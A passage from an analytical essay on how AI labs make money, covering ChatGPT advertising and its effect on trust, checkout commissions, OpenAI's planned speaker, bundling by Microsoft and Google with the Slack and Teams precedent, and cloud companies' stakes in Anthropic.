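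To reach the 2027 target, OpenAI would have to average almost four times its Cyber Monday pace all year. Google took 15 years to reach $100 billion in ad revenue and Meta took 14, according to Cafetech in English. The online advertising market is much larger now, which makes faster growth possible, but OpenAI would have to take much of the money from Google and Meta.

It is still unclear how well the ads work. OpenAI cites an online retailer that made $3 in sales for each dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. At that rate, a shop that keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar of sales would lose 10 cents on every dollar spent on ads, unless some customers came back. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure. Growing ad sales suggest that many advertisers are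 satisfied, although some are probably still spending money they set aside for experiments.

### What free users could be worth

Meta earned about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, or about $56 for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who used its apps daily. Google doesn't publish a count of its users, but if it has 5 billion, its ad revenue of about $295 billion comes to $59 per user.

OpenAI's costs were about $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $76 billion a year at that rate. The table shows how much of these costs its 1.1 billion free users could cover.

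| Yearly ad revenue per free user | Total | Share of OpenAI's yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, the pace before the holidays | $2 billion | 3% |
| $2.70, the pace after Cyber Monday | $3 billion | 4% |
| $10, enough for the 2027 target | $11 billion | 14% |
| $36, the value implied by the 2030 target | $40 billion | 52% |
| $56, Meta's average | $62 billion | 81% |

The $36 comes from dividing $100 billion by the 2.75 billion weekly users that OpenAI hopes to have by 2030. At the second-quarter rate, OpenAI was losing about $49 billion a year. To cover that, ads would have to bring in about $45 a year per free user, even if selling the ads cost nothing.

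OpenAI may not be able to match Meta's average of $56. At 4 cents for each ad shown, that would require 1,400 ads a year, or nearly four a day, while $2.70 requires only 68 a year. People scroll past dozens of ads in one Instagram session, but someone who opens ChatGPT twice a week would have to see ads on almost everything to average four a day. To reach $56, OpenAI would need much more valuable clicks, more frequent use or both.

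Revenue per user also depends on where users live. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 from each user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 from each user in Asia and the Pacific. OpenAI would therefore gain much less from its next 100 million users in India than from persuading Americans to use ChatGPT for shopping.

### Commissions on purchases

A lab can also take a commission on purchases made through its chatbot. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for businesses, would follow. OpenAI planned to take a cut of each sale, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026).

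Few merchants took part. In early March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). Shoppers were also hesitant. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's customers were three times as likely to complete a purchase when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website as when they checked out inside the chat.

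OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). Purchases moved to retailers' own websites and their apps within ChatGPT. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* points out that this leaves ChatGPT referring customers to shops, as search engines always have. Search engines make money from such referrals by selling ads, and OpenAI has been doing the same.

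OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things by card. The user has to approve each purchase, and the agent never sees the card number (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At first, only American Pro subscribers can use it. OpenAI isn't taking a commission yet, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026).

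Commissions would need a very large volume of sales to matter. At a 3% commission, OpenAI would have to handle $100 billion of purchases a year to earn the $3 billion that ads bring in at their Cyber Monday pace. That is $83 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. An agent that reorders groceries every week could plausibly reach that amount per user in rich countries, but only if shops let agents make purchases. Owen says Amazon blocks them, although it has agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

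Commissions are also harder than ads to keep separate from advice. An ad can go in a box below the answer, but when an agent chooses a product and buys it, the choice is itself the advice. A lab that earns 5% from one shop and nothing from another therefore has a reason to favour the first. It could remove that reason by charging the user a fixed fee, or by charging every shop the same rate, though shops that refused to pay that rate would still be at a disadvantage.

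### Evidence on trust

Tang and colleagues tested ads inside a chatbot's answers in *GenAI Advertising* (2024). They gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled personalised product recommendations in its answers, or one that labelled them. Participants had trouble noticing the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and less trustworthy.

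The experiment suggests that a lab could profit from hidden advertising for some time before users objected, and then lose their trust quickly. The finding applies less to ChatGPT's current ads, which are labeled and appear outside the answer. Participants also used the chatbot only briefly, so the study can't show whether people get used to ads over months, as they did with search engines.

OpenAI said in March that it had seen no effect from ads on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. In August it said those measures remained strong. It hasn't published them, and it has an interest in the result. A better test would be to withhold ads from a random group of free users for a year and compare them with free users who see ads on how often they return, what they ask about and how many start to pay.

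The last comparison matters because a customer on the $20 plan pays $240 a year, as much as about 90 free users bring in at the Cyber Monday pace. If ads made one free user in 90 decide against subscribing, the lost subscriptions would cancel out the ad revenue. Ads could also increase subscriptions, since anyone who dislikes them can pay to remove them.

*LLM Ads Explained* notes that the AI search company Perplexity tried advertising and gave it up. Perplexity is much smaller than OpenAI, so the little it could earn from ads may have mattered as much as any concern about trust.

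### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and ran a Super Bowl commercial to say so. In a post called *Claude is a space to think*, it explained that many conversations with Claude are personal and that others involve concentrated work in which an ad would be out of place. Its example was a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant that depends on advertising would have a reason to look for something to sell that user, as well as for the cause of the problem. Anthropic also argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would reward the company for making people use Claude more often or for longer.

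The policy allows Claude to help with shopping when the user asks. It isn't permanent, since Anthropic said only that it would explain any change to it.

Altman called the commercials "dishonest" and said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. He added that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the entire United States. His remark also supports a different objection, that Anthropic gives up very little revenue by not running ads. If Claude had 100 million free users, ads at $2.70 per user would bring in $270 million a year, or 0.4% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. Even at Meta's average revenue per user, ads would add only 8%.

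The promise probably doesn't win Anthropic many large customers either, because ChatGPT's business plans have no ads. Its main disadvantage may come later. If Mallaby is right that people will find it hard to leave an assistant that holds years of information about them, Anthropic is losing the chance to become that assistant for people who won't pay. Without ads, it has to limit free use more tightly or fund it from business sales.

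### What Google and Meta already have

Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and in AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot. *LLM Ads Explained* notes that these ads come from campaigns that advertisers already run on Google. An existing advertiser can therefore appear in AI answers without hiring anyone, writing new ads or setting up new tracking.

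Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, which lets it earn money from AI conversations without putting ads in them. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may later see an ad for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics, and it initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. OpenAI has no social network on which to show such ads later, so it has to show them during conversations or forgo the revenue.

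OpenAI has quickly built its own advertising tools. It sells ads through the large agency groups Dentsu, Omnicom, Publicis and WPP, and has introduced a service that lets small businesses buy ads themselves. By August it had more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and advertisers were paying by the click or for results in most campaigns, which reduces their risk in trying a new platform.

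OpenAI will find it harder to catch up in number of advertisers. It has tens of thousands, while Google and Meta have millions. In the auction described earlier, the running club paid $2.50 a click only because the shoe shop was bidding against it. Without the shop, the club would have paid OpenAI's minimum price. A platform with more bidders therefore earns more from the same user asking the same question, and can spend the difference on a better free service.

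Google can also wait to put ads in its assistant. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. As long as search ads pay for Gemini, Google can offer it without ads to people who dislike the ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI can't match that without giving up its ad revenue.

### Which labs need advertising

A lab that sells mainly to businesses can stay independent without ads. Anthropic nearly covers its costs without them. If a price war eliminated its margins, ads shown to its relatively few free users wouldn't make up the loss.

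A consumer lab needs ads to keep a very large free service, but how much the ads must earn depends on which costs they have to cover. OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on serving customers in the first quarter, an annual rate of $14 billion. It doesn't say how much of that went on free users. If half did, each free user costs about $6 a year, a little over twice what ads bring in per user at the Cyber Monday pace. OpenAI could plausibly earn $6 a year per free user within a year or two, which would cover the cost of serving them, but it is far less likely to reach the $45 needed to cover all its losses.

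OpenAI could instead charge more people. If 3% of its free users took the $8-a-month plan, they would pay about $3.2 billion a year, slightly more than ads bring in now. But tighter limits on free use would drive many of the remaining free users to Gemini or Meta AI, as Mallaby argued about paywalls.

A lab whose business rests on consumers who don't pay therefore almost needs ads to stay independent, though ads alone aren't enough. OpenAI depends less on those consumers now that businesses provide most of its revenue. It could probably survive without ads as a smaller company that sells to businesses and subscribers, but it would have to give up much of the audience that sets it apart from Anthropic. Going public may make that choice harder, since MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicts that public shareholders will press for more ad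 revenue, while OpenAI has promised to put users' trust first.

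## Devices and bundles of products

A lab can also earn money by selling its model as part of another product, such as a device or a suite of office software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta already own products like these, so they can offer an assistant to people who weren't looking for one. OpenAI is building its own device, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell bundles of tools for a single monthly price.

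### What owning the device gives a lab

The company that makes a phone chooses its default assistant, and that position is valuable because most people never change the default. Evidence in the American government's antitrust case against Google showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The phone is a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and Apple took a large share of what Google earned from searches on it.

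A phone's maker can also let its own assistant read messages, check the calendar and see the screen. A lab's app has only the access that the maker's rules and the user's permission allow, and the maker can change the rules.

Apple also charges a fee of up to 30% on the first year of a subscription bought in an iPhone app, or up to $6 a month on a $20 plan. If 10 million people bought a $20 ChatGPT plan that way, OpenAI would pay Apple up to $720 million in the first year. OpenAI can avoid the fee by selling subscriptions on its website, but some customers won't bother to go there.

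But hardware is expensive and hard to correct. A lab can replace a disappointing model within weeks, but recalling a million speakers is harder. Buyers also usually pay for a device once, while the lab pays for computing every time the device answers. Amazon sold its Echo speakers cheaply, hoping owners would shop through them, but few did. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

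### OpenAI's speaker

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. It paid in shares, so the deal used little of the cash it needs for computing. The first consumer product from the purchase will be a speaker with no screen. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) gives a price of $300 to $400 and describes a metal ring the size of a hockey puck, with cameras, a battery and parts that move when it responds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, adds that it will control home appliances, respond to messages and learn about its owner from their emails.

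OpenAI's speaker isn't on sale yet. In February MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reported that it would launch in early 2027, with a lamp also in development and glasses under consideration. In July Horne's *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to show the speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027. The latest leak, from Bloomberg's Mark Gurman in early December, still gives a 2027 release. IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026) relays his report that OpenAI is building the speaker around Dots, the personal agents that can already read a user's email and calendar and shop with ChatGPT Wallet. Meta has a similar device called Muse Charm.

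The only device OpenAI has sold so far is the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad for programmers. *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an interview in which Brockman spoke of a "family of devices", and TechSpot says that OpenAI hopes eventually to make hardware that can replace the smartphone. The smartphone has the default position and the personal data. A home speaker gives OpenAI some of both, but its owner will still carry an iPhone or an Android phone everywhere else.

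Apple is trying to slow the project down, or at least to protect its own. In July it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer, accusing them of extracting secrets about product design, manufacturing and suppliers from former Apple staff. Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI. *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's confidential information. OpenAI denies the accusations and says that an employee who returned to Apple took more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the data on 14 employees' devices.

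A court order against using Apple's trade secrets would not itself bar OpenAI from selling a speaker, but it could delay the product if OpenAI had to redesign a part or change a process. Apple alleges, for example, that OpenAI misled one of its manufacturing partners into using a confidential metal-finishing technique.

If OpenAI sells the speaker for $350 and has $100 left after paying for parts, assembly and retailers, it would have to sell 65 million to recover the price of io. If answering an owner's questions costs $2 a month, that would use up the $100 in a little over four years. The speaker makes more sense as a way to sell subscriptions. If OpenAI sold 10 million speakers, and a quarter of the buyers took out a $20-a-month plan they wouldn't otherwise have bought, it would gain $600 million a year, or about 1% of its present revenue.

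Even a popular first device would do little for OpenAI's finances in the next few years. Its value is the chance that it leads to a later device that people use instead of a phone.

### What happened to Humane

Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, tried to build such a device. It raised more than $230 million and in April 2024 released the AI Pin, a small computer that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. The Pin had a camera, a phone connection and a projector that displayed text on the user's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month.

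Reviewers found Humane's AI Pin slow, hot and often wrong. The Verge reported that Humane had shipped about 10,000 Pins, though it had hoped to ship 100,000 in the first year, and that returns outnumbered sales over the summer of 2024. In February 2025 the computer maker HP agreed to buy Humane's software, patents and much of its staff for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. HP didn't want the Pin, so Humane stopped selling it and, ten days later, shut down the servers it relied on.

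Humane's assistant was the default on its own device, the Pin, and Humane had full access to what the device recorded and paid no app store fees. The Pin still failed, because it did the same things as its owner's phone, but worse. OpenAI is in a better position. It has better models than Humane could use in 2024 and can advertise a speaker to its more than a billion users. It can also afford a failure that would put a start-up out of business. But a speaker also competes with phones, and with much cheaper speakers from Amazon, which includes its Alexa+ assistant in its Prime delivery subscription.

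### Who pays whom for Siri

Apple, by contrast, controls an enormous number of devices but fell behind in AI models, so in June 2026 it announced a new version of its assistant, Siri, built on Google's technology. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) describes the models as jointly developed by the two companies, based on Gemini and adapted to run both on Apple's devices and on its private cloud system. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple's software chief says the system never stores users' data.

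Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for the model used in Siri, according to Bloomberg. Google pays Apple about twenty times as much for search. The direction of payment depends on which company can earn money from the user. When someone searches in Apple's browser, Google sells ads beside the results and shares the income with Apple. When someone asks Siri a question, Google sells no ad and gains no customer, so it charges Apple for the model.

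ChatGPT's place on the iPhone is an intermediate case. Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since 2024, and Bloomberg reported at the time that neither Apple nor OpenAI was paying the other. OpenAI supplied answers at its own expense in return for a chance to win subscribers. Two years later, the two companies are in court, and Google supplies the model behind Siri itself.

Apple also talked to Anthropic, but Gurman has said that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price rising steeply, and that Apple chose Google instead. If that is right, a pure lab lost the contract to a platform company that could accept less. Google already earns far more than the fee from Apple's customers through search, and it had that income to protect. Still, Anthropic may have been sensible to turn down a huge number of low-paying users, because it was short of computing power and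 $1 billion is less than 2% of its yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that the agreement makes Apple too dependent on a competitor. The risk is real because rebuilding Siri around another model would take time. But customers see Apple's brand, and when the contract ends Apple can ask every lab for an offer. Apple's decision to rent a model matters more for whether labs will be absorbed, because it had the cash and a strong reason to buy a smaller one.

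### How a bundle can shut out a rival

Bundling means selling several products together for one price. A platform company can gain from bundling even if its individual products are no better than competitors'.

Suppose a platform company sells an office suite and an AI assistant to two customers, a law firm and a design studio. The law firm would pay $30 for the suite and $10 for the assistant. The studio would pay $20 for each. If the company sells the products separately, it earns the most from the suite by charging $20, because both customers buy it and the company earns $40. It earns $20 from the assistant whether it charges $10 and sells two or charges $20 and sells one. The total is $60. But each customer values the two products together at $40, so the company could sell both as a bundle for $32 and earn $64.

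Now a lab considers offering an equally good assistant, which would cost it $15 to develop. If the platform company sells its assistant separately for $10, the lab can charge slightly less, win both customers and earn almost $20. If the platform company sells the $32 bundle instead, a customer who switches to the lab also gives up the office suite. The bundle is worth $8 more to each customer than it costs, so the law firm would switch only if the lab charged less than $2, and the studio only if the lab charged less than $12. The lab could earn at most about $12, by selling only to the studio. That is less than the $15 development cost, so it stays out. The platform company didn't have to cut its price to keep the lab out, since the bundle costs $2 more than the two products would separately, at $20 and $10.

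*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) explains why large bundles earn even more. A seller doesn't know how much each customer values each product, so a single price is too high for some customers and too low for others. Over many products, these differences average out. Suppose 100 customers' values for each product are spread evenly between $0 and $100. A company selling one product alone earns the most by charging $50, when half the customers buy and it earns $2,500. If it bundles a very large number of such products, nearly every customer values the bundle at close to $50 per product. The company can charge almost that much, sell to almost everyone and earn nearly $5,000 per product.

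Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, examines how bundling affects a competitor with only one product. The results below are for every 100 customers, with two products and the same spread of values.

| How the established company sells | Its revenue before a rival enters | The most a one-product rival can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, at $50 each | $5,000 | Just under $2,500 |
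| As a bundle at $100 | $5,000 | About $1,480 |
| As a bundle at $80 | $5,440 | About $1,050 |

Selling the bundle at $100 costs the established company nothing but cuts the rival's potential earnings by about 40%. Lowering the price to $80 raises the company's revenue and cuts the rival's potential earnings by almost 60%. Nalebuff concludes that bundling benefits a company much more by keeping competitors out than by setting prices closer to what each customer is willing to pay.

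Both models leave out running costs, or treat them as very small. That is reasonable for a word processor, where one more user costs almost nothing, but an assistant costs money each time someone uses it. Suppose a large bundle contains many products that each cost $60 per customer to run, and customers value each one at $50 on average. The company would lose money on every bundle it sold. It would do better to sell each product separately for $80 to the 20 customers in a hundred who want it most, for a profit of $400 per product. Giving an assistant to everybody therefore makes less sense the more computing it uses.

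### Copilot, Gemini and Muse

The cost of running an assistant helps explain why Microsoft hasn't added its best one to every copy of Office. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, launched as an extra at $30 per user per month. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors it had 15 million paid seats, out of more than 450 million business seats for its office suites. At full price, those paid seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year. If Microsoft gave Copilot to all 450 million and each seat cost $5 a month to serve, it would spend $27 billion a year.

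In January 2025 Microsoft added a limited version of Copilot to its American consumer plans and raised their price by $3 a month. If all of its roughly 90 million consumer subscribers paid that much extra, Microsoft would take in another $3.2 billion a year, slightly more than ChatGPT's ads would bring in over a year at their Cyber Monday pace. Many of those subscribers may never have opened Copilot. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft over the change, alleging that it hid a cheaper, Copilot-free plan from customers.

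Google used to sell Gemini to businesses as an extra for Workspace, its office suite, at $20 or more per user per month. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the business plans and raised the price of a typical plan from $12 to $14. A company with 1,000 staff that bought Gemini for 100 of them at $20 each would have paid $2,000 a month for it. The $2 increase for all 1,000 staff also comes to $2,000 a month, but now they all have Gemini. A lab that wants to sell those staff a $20 subscription has to show that its assistant is worth $20 more than the one their employer already pays for.

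Like Microsoft, Google includes the cheaper uses of AI in its bundles and charges separately for more expensive ones. It sells a more powerful system, Gemini Enterprise, which searches a company's data and runs agents. Google's parent company reported more than 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise in February 2026.

Meta's Muse is a personal agent for consumers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. About 200 million people in those countries used Facebook every day at the end of 2023, so perhaps one in twenty had tried Muse. Few start-ups could find 10 million users so quickly. But the ratio also implies that most people who saw Meta's promotion had not yet signed up, and the number of accounts doesn't measure weekly use.

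### Whether businesses pay twice

Many businesses buy ChatGPT or Claude even though their office software includes or offers an assistant. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American firms, publishes the share of its customers that pay each lab. In January 2026 more than a third paid OpenAI and about a fifth paid Anthropic, while only a few per cent paid Google separately. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, which probably raises the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. The data also leave out firms that use Gemini through Workspace, because that payment looks like an ordinary bill for office software. They therefore don't measure how many firms are content with the included assistant.

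Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the drug company Amgen had bought Copilot for 20,000 employees but that, about a year later, its staff were using ChatGPT. Copilot remained useful in Outlook and Teams because it had access to files in Microsoft's software, but staff preferred ChatGPT for research and for summarising scientific documents, where the quality of the answer mattered most.

Anthropic's accounts also support this. Nearly every large company pays Microsoft or Google for office software, yet Anthropic's revenue from businesses grew enormously in 2026. But most of that revenue came from metered use, much of it for programming or for products that customers build themselves. It is weak evidence about ordinary office work such as writing emails, for which the assistant included with the office software only has to be good enough.

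### Slack and Microsoft Teams

The most useful precedent is the dispute between Slack and Microsoft over office chat. Slack, which opened to the public in 2014, sold a program that let colleagues send messages and share files in channels instead of by email. TechCrunch reported in 2016 that Microsoft had considered bidding $8 billion for the company. Microsoft instead built its own version, Teams, which it launched in 2017 and included in the office suites that most large companies already had.

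By July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users, more than Slack, and by October 2020 it had 115 million. Some of that growth came from the pandemic, since Teams also offered video calls, which companies needed once their office workers were at home. But the bundle helped too, because a finance director looking for savings could see that the company was paying separately for Slack when it already had Teams.

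In July 2020, Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, accusing Microsoft of tying Teams to Office, forcing it onto computers and hiding its true cost. Less than five months later, Slack agreed to sell itself for $27.7 billion to Salesforce, a large seller of software for sales departments. The sale closed in July 2021.

Slack was growing quickly when Salesforce bought it. Its revenue rose 43%, to about $900 million, in the year to January 2021, and Salesforce paid more per share than Slack's shares had fetched on their first day of trading. But Slack was still losing money, and it lacked a sales force whose products large companies already budgeted for. Microsoft's bundle had that advantage, and Salesforce could offer it to Slack.

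The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023, three years after the complaint. In June 2024 it told Microsoft its preliminary view was that the company had abused its dominant position since at least April 2019. It was also concerned that rival chat tools didn't work well enough with Outlook and Word. The case ended in September 2025 with a settlement. The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* sets out the terms. Microsoft has to offer its suites without Teams at a lower price, let customers on long contracts switch to them, open certain functions to competing tools and let customers take their messages elsewhere. The pricing terms last seven years, and the terms on data and compatibility last ten. The Commission made no finding that Microsoft had broken the law, but it can fine the company up to 10% of its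 worldwide turnover if it breaks these commitments.

Under the settlement, Microsoft now charges at least €8 less per user per month for its main enterprise suites without Teams. That is roughly the price of Slack's cheapest paid plan, so a large company can drop Teams and buy Slack with the savings, but a small firm on the Business Basic plan saves only €1.50 per user. The Commission had got Microsoft to widen some of these price differences by 50% after consulting competitors and customers on Microsoft's first offer.

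The settlement came too late for Slack as an independent company. It came more than five years after the complaint, and Salesforce had owned Slack for four of those years.

### How far the comparison goes

Microsoft and Google now reach the same buyers that Microsoft reached then, through software those buyers will keep whatever happens to AI. They also hold the emails and documents that an office assistant needs. A lab's assistant can connect to this data only on terms the platform company sets, and that kind of control over access was one of the Commission's concerns about Teams. Salesforce, which now owns Slack, used similar power in 2025 when it changed its terms to stop other companies' AI search tools from copying and storing Slack messages in bulk.

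The settlement gives the labs little protection because it covers Teams and not Copilot. A complaint about an assistant would need a new case, which regulators might take years to decide. Pure labs do have one advantage that Slack didn't, because the Commission has already worked out a remedy for this kind of bundle.

The biggest difference between Teams and an AI agent is the running cost. Each additional Teams user cost Microsoft very little, so it could bundle the product without limiting its use. It can't do that with an agent that spends an hour reading a company's contracts. As long as the most valuable work uses a lot of computing, customers will pay separately for it whichever supplier they choose, and the lab can compete for that spending on equal terms.

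Workplace chat tools such as Slack and Teams also work best when everyone at a company uses the same one, so the whole company tends to end up on the one included in its bundle. By contrast, one engineer can use Claude while a colleague uses Copilot. This makes it easier for a lab to keep some users at a company that has a bundle, but equally easy for those users to leave.

Finally, Slack got nothing when a customer chose Teams, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still earn money when a customer chooses Copilot. Microsoft buys their models for it, starting with OpenAI's and adding Anthropic's in September 2025. Anthropic probably earns less from each person who uses Claude inside Copilot than from each of its own subscribers, and Microsoft can move the work to a cheaper model next year.

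### The labs' own bundles

Both pure labs have responded by adding more to their subscriptions. Paying ChatGPT users get the Codex programming tool, and the $20 plan has included Dots since early December. OpenAI also makes a web browser, Atlas, in which ChatGPT can read pages and fill in forms. Anthropic's subscriptions include Claude Code for programmers and Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer. Anthropic also makes versions of Claude that work inside Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint.

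These bundles should help labs keep customers, because someone who pays for one tool may find a use for another and then has more to lose by cancelling. But Bakos and Brynjolfsson's reasoning implies that they are weaker than Microsoft's. A large bundle is valuable because customers' opinions of its parts vary independently, so someone who dislikes PowerPoint may still depend on Excel. Nearly every part of a lab's bundle, however, relies on the same model. If a rival releases a better one, the coding tool, the browser and the office agent all become less attractive at once.

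The labs' tools also run mostly on other companies' platforms. Claude in Excel needs Microsoft's permission, and a browser agent needs permission from websites, which Amazon does not give. Dots can manage someone's inbox only if the email provider, often Google, continues to allow access. OpenAI's speaker won't change that, because the emails it uses to learn about its user will still be on Google's or Microsoft's servers.

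A lab can own the record of how it has worked for someone, and Mallaby expects this to give labs an advantage if they survive long enough. But Muse and Gemini can build up the same record without needing to charge $20 a month.

### Copying a lab without buying it

A platform company's bundle can take a lab's customers without bringing the lab any closer to a takeover. Microsoft had the chance to buy Slack but copied it instead, which left Slack separate from Microsoft but smaller than it might have been. Copying a chat program was cheap, while matching a frontier model costs billions of dollars. But Google and Meta already spend that much, and buying Anthropic at its early December price would cost them trillions.

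How much a lab loses to bundles depends on what it sells. Subscriptions, the product most like an assistant included in a bundle, are only 21% of Anthropic's revenue. If bundles had taken half of its subscriptions in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $1.8 billion of revenue and $1.5 billion of gross profit, and its adjusted profit would have fallen from $2.5 billion to about $1 billion. It would have had less to spend on research but could still have covered most of its spending itself.

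OpenAI is more exposed, because consumers choose assistants more casually than programmers do and the alternatives are free. If consumers still provide $20 billion of its roughly $50 billion in yearly revenue, and a quarter of that went to assistants that come with a phone or a social network, OpenAI would lose $5 billion in revenue a year, on top of operating losses already running at about $49 billion. Investors would have to cover the difference, and they might expect the shift to continue.

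A company whose product is copied may therefore be sold later, as Slack was, but probably not to the company that copied it. Salesforce bought Slack because it was competing with Microsoft and had no chat product of comparable reach. Among today's platform companies, Apple is closest to Salesforce's position. It has about 2.5 billion devices in use and no frontier model of its own, but it has chosen to pay Google a reported $1 billion a year to use its model instead of buying a lab.

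## Dependence on cloud companies

The companies that rent computing to Anthropic and OpenAI also own shares in them, resell their models and compete with them. Google, for example, owns 13.4% of Anthropic, rents it chips and data centres, sells Claude to its cloud customers, and offers them its competing model, Gemini. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

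A cloud company has a different kind of power over a lab as its supplier, reseller and competitor. As a supplier, it decides how much computing the lab can buy beyond its contract, and at what price. As a reseller, it manages the customer's account and billing. As a competitor, it has a reason to use what it learns in the other two roles.

Google's shares in Anthropic give it only a weak reason to want the lab to do well. If Google charges Anthropic an extra $100 million for computing, it gains $100 million as a supplier and bears only $13.4 million of Anthropic's loss as a shareholder. Similarly, when a customer leaves Claude for Gemini, Google earns all the profit on the new customer and bears about 13 cents of each dollar that Anthropic loses.

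### How the money goes round

Critics call many of these deals circular because part of the money a cloud company invests in a lab comes back to it as revenue. For example, a cloud company might buy 10% of a lab for $10 billion, and the lab might agree to spend that money on the cloud company's computing.

1. The cloud company pays the lab $10 billion and receives shares.
2. The lab pays the $10 billion back for computing. The cloud company records $10 billion of revenue and, if the computing cost it $6 billion to provide, $4 billion of profit.
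3. A year later, another investor buys shares in the lab at twice the price. The cloud company's shares are now worth $20 billion, so it records a gain of $10 billion.

The cloud company has reported $14 billion of profit, but it has $6 billion less cash than when it started. Whether the profit lasts depends on how the lab pays for its computing next time. If it can pay with money from its own customers, the first $10 billion was an ordinary investment in a growing business. If it can pay only with more of the cloud company's money, the cloud company will lose the revenue when it stops investing.

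Anthropic looks like an ordinary investment by this test. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, or 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with it. Google has invested about $33 billion, or 27% of the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Customers have been paying enough to cover Anthropic's computing costs, which were about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against revenue of about $33 billion.

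Cloud companies have recorded large gains on their shares in the labs. In the second quarter, Amazon's net profit of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income, mainly from its stake in Anthropic, according to 第一财经. Google's parent Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion. Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that an investor's gain of this kind can appear as a charge in the lab's accounts. Much of Anthropic's $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes arose this way.

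### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in about $8 billion before 2026. Amazon and Google both invested much more in 2026, and Google bought about $10 billion of the shares that Anthropic sold privately alongside its listing.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
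| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Stake after the listing, without votes | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Further funding available, on conditions | Up to $15 billion | Probably up to $10 billion |

Amazon also holds notes that would greatly increase its stake, to 23.6%, if they all converted into shares. A 12% cap, presumably measured on a count that includes more shares, prevents that for now, but Amazon can waive the cap at any time. Google's cap is 14.99%.

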